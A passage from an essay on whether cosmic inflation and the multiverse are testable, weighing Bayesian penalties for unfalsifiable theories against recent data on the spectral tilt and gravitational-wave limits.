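With this penalty, the sharp theory wins even when the measured value is 0.4. Gubitosi and colleagues report that it is favored by about 10<sup>129</sup> to 1, though their definitions seem to give about 500 million to 1. In either case, the sharp theory beats a theory that was compatible with the result, even though its own prediction missed by five standard errors. It is hard to see why anyone should believe the sharp theory after such a miss.

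They applied the same method to 85 of the simplest inflation models, using hypothetical measurements with a tilt between 0.92 and 1.01 and r between 0 and 0.45. For Higgs inflation, a model with the same potential as Starobinsky's, 73% of this range would have counted against the model. For inflation as a whole, only 31% would have counted against it. They expect this share to shrink if the more complicated models are included.

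| Rival to inflation as a whole | Bayes factor for the rival | Odds for the rival after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs inflation alone | 2.5 | about 300 to 1 |
| A theory in which light once travelled faster than gravity | 1.2 | about 100 to 1 |

Gubitosi and colleagues stress that the first comparison is hypothetical, because they picked Higgs inflation after seeing that it fits. The second rival predicts no gravitational waves.

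### Two replies from Bayesians

In *Falisifiability versus Testability in Cosmology* (2015), the cosmologist Peter Coles, who blogs as telescoper, rejected the claim that Bayes factors always favor unfalsifiable theories. The simple example supports him, since the Bayes factor favors the sharp theory whenever the measured value is within about 0.05 of the theory's prediction. Coles also thinks falsifiability is the wrong standard. Scientists rarely prove or disprove anything outright, so he asks only whether data could change a theory's probability.

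He agrees with part of the complaint, though. He finds it hard to argue that inflation as a whole is testable at present, because nobody knows what came before it or how to distribute probability over its models, and it is unclear which theory to compare it with. But a theory that nobody has tested yet may still be testable, and he thinks better experiments are needed.

The physicist Ted Bunn made a similar case in *I'll take Bayes over Popper any day* (2015). He considers a hypothesis scientific if we can imagine experiments that would push its probability arbitrarily close to one, and others that would push it arbitrarily close to zero. He accused Gubitosi and colleagues of reasoning backwards from the conclusion they wanted. The universe may have begun with inflation even if the theory is inconvenient to test.

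Bunn's last point seems right, though his appeal to Bayes's theorem doesn't settle which prior to use. The better objection is that the proposed prior depends on the precision of the instruments, which Gubitosi and colleagues acknowledge is unusual. If engineers build a more precise telescope, a sharp theory's predictivity rises, and so does its prior weight, before anyone has used the telescope. That makes sense for a measure of how easily data could refute a theory, but not for the probability that the theory is true.

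The penalty doesn't always count against inflation either. *Bayes' Theorem, Inflation, and the Ekpyrotic Universe* (2022) applied it when comparing inflation with a model of the kind Steinhardt prefers, in which the universe contracted slowly before the big bang. The comparison still very strongly favored inflation.

### What the data have done to the models

While this argument went on, other cosmologists compared the models one at a time. In *Hunting Down the Best Model of Inflation with Bayesian Evidence*, Martin, Ringeval and Trotta (2010) calculated Bayes factors for two broad classes, small-field and large-field models, which differ in how much the inflaton's value changes. The data of the time favored the small-field class by only about 3 to 1.

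*Cosmic Inflation at the Crossroads* (Martin, Ringeval and Vennin, 2024) extended the survey to 287 models, all with a single slowly rolling field. Martin and colleagues averaged each model's score over its adjustable parameters and the possible histories of reheating. More than 40% of the models scored at least 148 times worse than the best, and they consider these ruled out. About 20% scored within a factor of 2.7 of the best. Because they gave every model the same prior probability, the models they consider ruled out now have at most about 4% of the total probability.

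Much of the evidence against particular versions of inflation came from limits on gravitational waves. The BICEP/Keck experiments, which succeeded BICEP2, lowered the upper limit on r from 0.09 to 0.062 and then to 0.036. *First constraints on causal sources of primordial gravitational waves* (2026) combined their data with those of other telescopes and satellites and reached a limit of 0.033. In one of the simplest models, the energy is proportional to the square of the field's value, and r should be about 0.13 to 0.16. The BICEP2 signal would have fit this model fairly well. The review *Inflation (2025)* (2023) reports strong evidence against this model and a similar one that uses the fourth power.

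The tilt is less settled. The next table combines figures from Renata Kallosh and Linde's *On the Present Status of Inflationary Cosmology* (2025), from *Constraints on Attractor Models of Inflation and Reheating* (2025) and from Wang and colleagues. ACT is the Atacama Cosmology Telescope in Chile, SPT is the South Pole Telescope, and DESI is an instrument that maps galaxy positions. The last column compares each value with 0.967, the highest tilt that Starobinsky's model predicts.

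| Data | Tilt | Standard errors above 0.967 |
|---|---|---|
| Planck | 0.9649 ± 0.0044 | Below it |
| ACT | 0.9666 ± 0.0077 | Below it |
| Planck and SPT | 0.9636 ± 0.0035 | Below it |
| Planck and ACT | 0.9709 ± 0.0038 | 1.0 |
| Planck, ACT and DESI | 0.9743 ± 0.0034 | 2.1 |
| The same, with newer DESI data | 0.9752 ± 0.0030 | 2.7 |
| Planck, ACT and DESI, with SPT added | 0.9728 ± 0.0027 | 2.1 |

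Until 2025 Starobinsky's model was the standard example of a version of inflation that fits the data. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) placed it on the edge of the region that the combined data allow at two standard errors. It is too early to abandon the model, because its poorer fit comes almost entirely from the galaxy data. Those data disagree with the microwave background measurements by about 2.8 standard errors, so one of the data sets may contain an error.

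Physicists have already found ways to make the model fit the data again. Wang and colleagues add four small steps to its potential and get a tilt of 0.977, which agrees with the combined data. They were mainly looking for models that also produce strong fluctuations on small scales, so the steps have another purpose. But the change resembles the ad hoc rescues that Popper criticized, because the steps add adjustable numbers for their height, spacing, position and sharpness.

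The Bayesian calculation penalizes such additions. *Constraining primordial oscillations and inflationary particle production* (2026) tested models that add ripples to the otherwise smooth pattern of fluctuations. With the best settings, the general versions of these models made the data up to about 87 times as probable as the smooth model did. After averaging over all the settings, however, the smooth model made the data 13 to 47 times as probable as the general versions did. A narrower version with a single burst of particle production did about as well as the smooth model.

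### Losing versions without losing odds

More than 40% of inflation's models have failed, but that alone doesn't show whether the family's score has fallen relative to a rival's. The score also depends on how well the surviving models predicted the data. When the digits were assumed to come from an unstated place in pi, with every place weighted equally, the family scored about as well as random digits, even though each new digit eliminated about nine-tenths of the remaining places.

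The limit on r shows that we also need a way to choose the prior. We can compare inflation with a rival that predicts no gravitational waves, treating 0.036 as a sharp cut-off, so that larger values of r are impossible and smaller ones all fit equally well. If inflation's prior weight is spread evenly over values of r from 0 to 0.2, only 18% of it survives, and the odds shift toward the rival by a factor of 5.6. If the weight is spread evenly over the logarithm of r, from r = 0.0001 to 0.2, about 77% survives and the factor is 1.3. Although the measurement is the same, the result depends on how the prior spreads its weight, as it did with the frequencies of pi's digits, and physicists have no agreed way to choose that spread for r.

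The most damaging result for a family of models would be one that contradicts all of them. Martin and colleagues say that inflation made a prediction that risked such a result before anyone could check it, namely that the tilt would be close to 1 but not exactly 1. A measured tilt of 0.5 would have contradicted every simple model. The combined data now put the tilt about ten standard errors below 1.

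Even then, physicists could have turned to more complicated models. If the fluctuations turned out to have ripples, the simplest class of models would fail as a whole, but somebody could add a bump to the potential. If other anomalies appeared, somebody could add more fields. Martin and colleagues, who describe this process, admit that it has no end in principle, but they say the same of quantum field theory, the framework of particle physics. Physicists refuted particular versions of that framework until they arrived at the standard model, and nobody tries to refute the framework as such.

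This is a good answer to the charge that inflation is unscientific. So far, though, particle physicists have one version of their theory that predicted a long series of measurements, while cosmologists have dozens of versions of inflation that fit the data about equally well.

### Nobody has the list

Inflation resembles the theory that a string of digits comes from pi, starting at an unstated place, because each version is exact enough to be ruled out on its own. People disagree only about how to weight the versions of the pi theory, but for inflation Martin and colleagues also had to choose which versions to list. Of the 287 models in their survey, 113 are new since the earlier one, and they dropped 19 old models, most of which needed extreme fine-tuning. Some models share a potential and differ only in the prior on its adjustable numbers. Giving each model a weight of 1/287 therefore favors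 the ideas that physicists have written up in the most variations.

New models also raise the problem of patterns noticed after the fact. Many of the 113 appeared after the Planck team published its first results in 2013, so their creators knew roughly what the models had to fit. As with the gambler's bets, only later data should count in a new model's favor. Hindsight helped less than one might expect. Many of the new models did no better than simple older ones, partly because the comparison penalizes extra adjustable parameters and partly because their creators had ignored reheating.

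The list is even harder to draw up if inflation leads to a multiverse. In many models, inflation never stops everywhere at once but ends in separate bubbles, and conditions may differ between bubbles. We can see only part of one bubble, so critics ask how anyone could test claims about the others.

The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *Beyond Falsifiability* (2018) that scientists should judge such theories like any others, by their prior credibility and how well they explain what we do observe. His main example is the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space. Before 1998 many physicists expected it to be exactly zero. Steven Weinberg had argued in 1987 that if the constant varies across a multiverse, observers should expect a small nonzero value, because galaxies can't form where it is large. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and a small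 nonzero constant is the easiest explanation. The result counted heavily against a value of zero and raised the odds of every theory that allowed another value, including the multiverse.

Observations could also directly rule out some multiverse models. If bubbles form often enough, ours should have collided with others, leaving circular marks in the microwave background. Cosmologists have looked for these marks and used the results to limit how often bubbles can form. Carroll doesn't think such searches will settle the matter. He can imagine that a century from now the probability of a multiverse will still be between 0.2 and 0.8.

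Sabine Hossenfelder, also a physicist, is less patient. In *Astrophysicists try to falsify multiverse, find they can't* (2018), she agrees that some types of multiverse are testable and says that those tested so far have failed. But infinitely many types remain. She was writing about computer simulations in which galaxies had trouble forming once the cosmological constant was more than about 100 times its real value. To calculate the probability of our own value from these simulations, the researchers needed a *measure*, a rule for how common each kind of universe is. Hossenfelder points out that a tiny probability would count only against the measure, and a believer could choose another.

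A theory isn't safe just because infinitely many of its versions are left, as the places in pi showed. But that argument assumes fixed prior weights, so it fails if a believer can change the weights after each failed version. The untestable versions cause a second difficulty. Like places in pi too remote to compute, they keep their initial share of the prior, so no data can push the family's Bayes factor below that share.

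Data can count against a theory that combines a multiverse with a measure, as they can against any other theory, but Carroll accepts that finding the right measure is a serious problem. In a reply to Carroll, also titled *Beyond Falsifiability*, the mathematician Peter Woit argues that some multiverse models are testable and wrong, while others predict nothing observable. Someone who bets on pi from an unstated place can at least number the possible places and divide her dollar among them. For the multiverse based on string theory, Woit says, physicists don't even know the set of possible universes over which they would need a measure.
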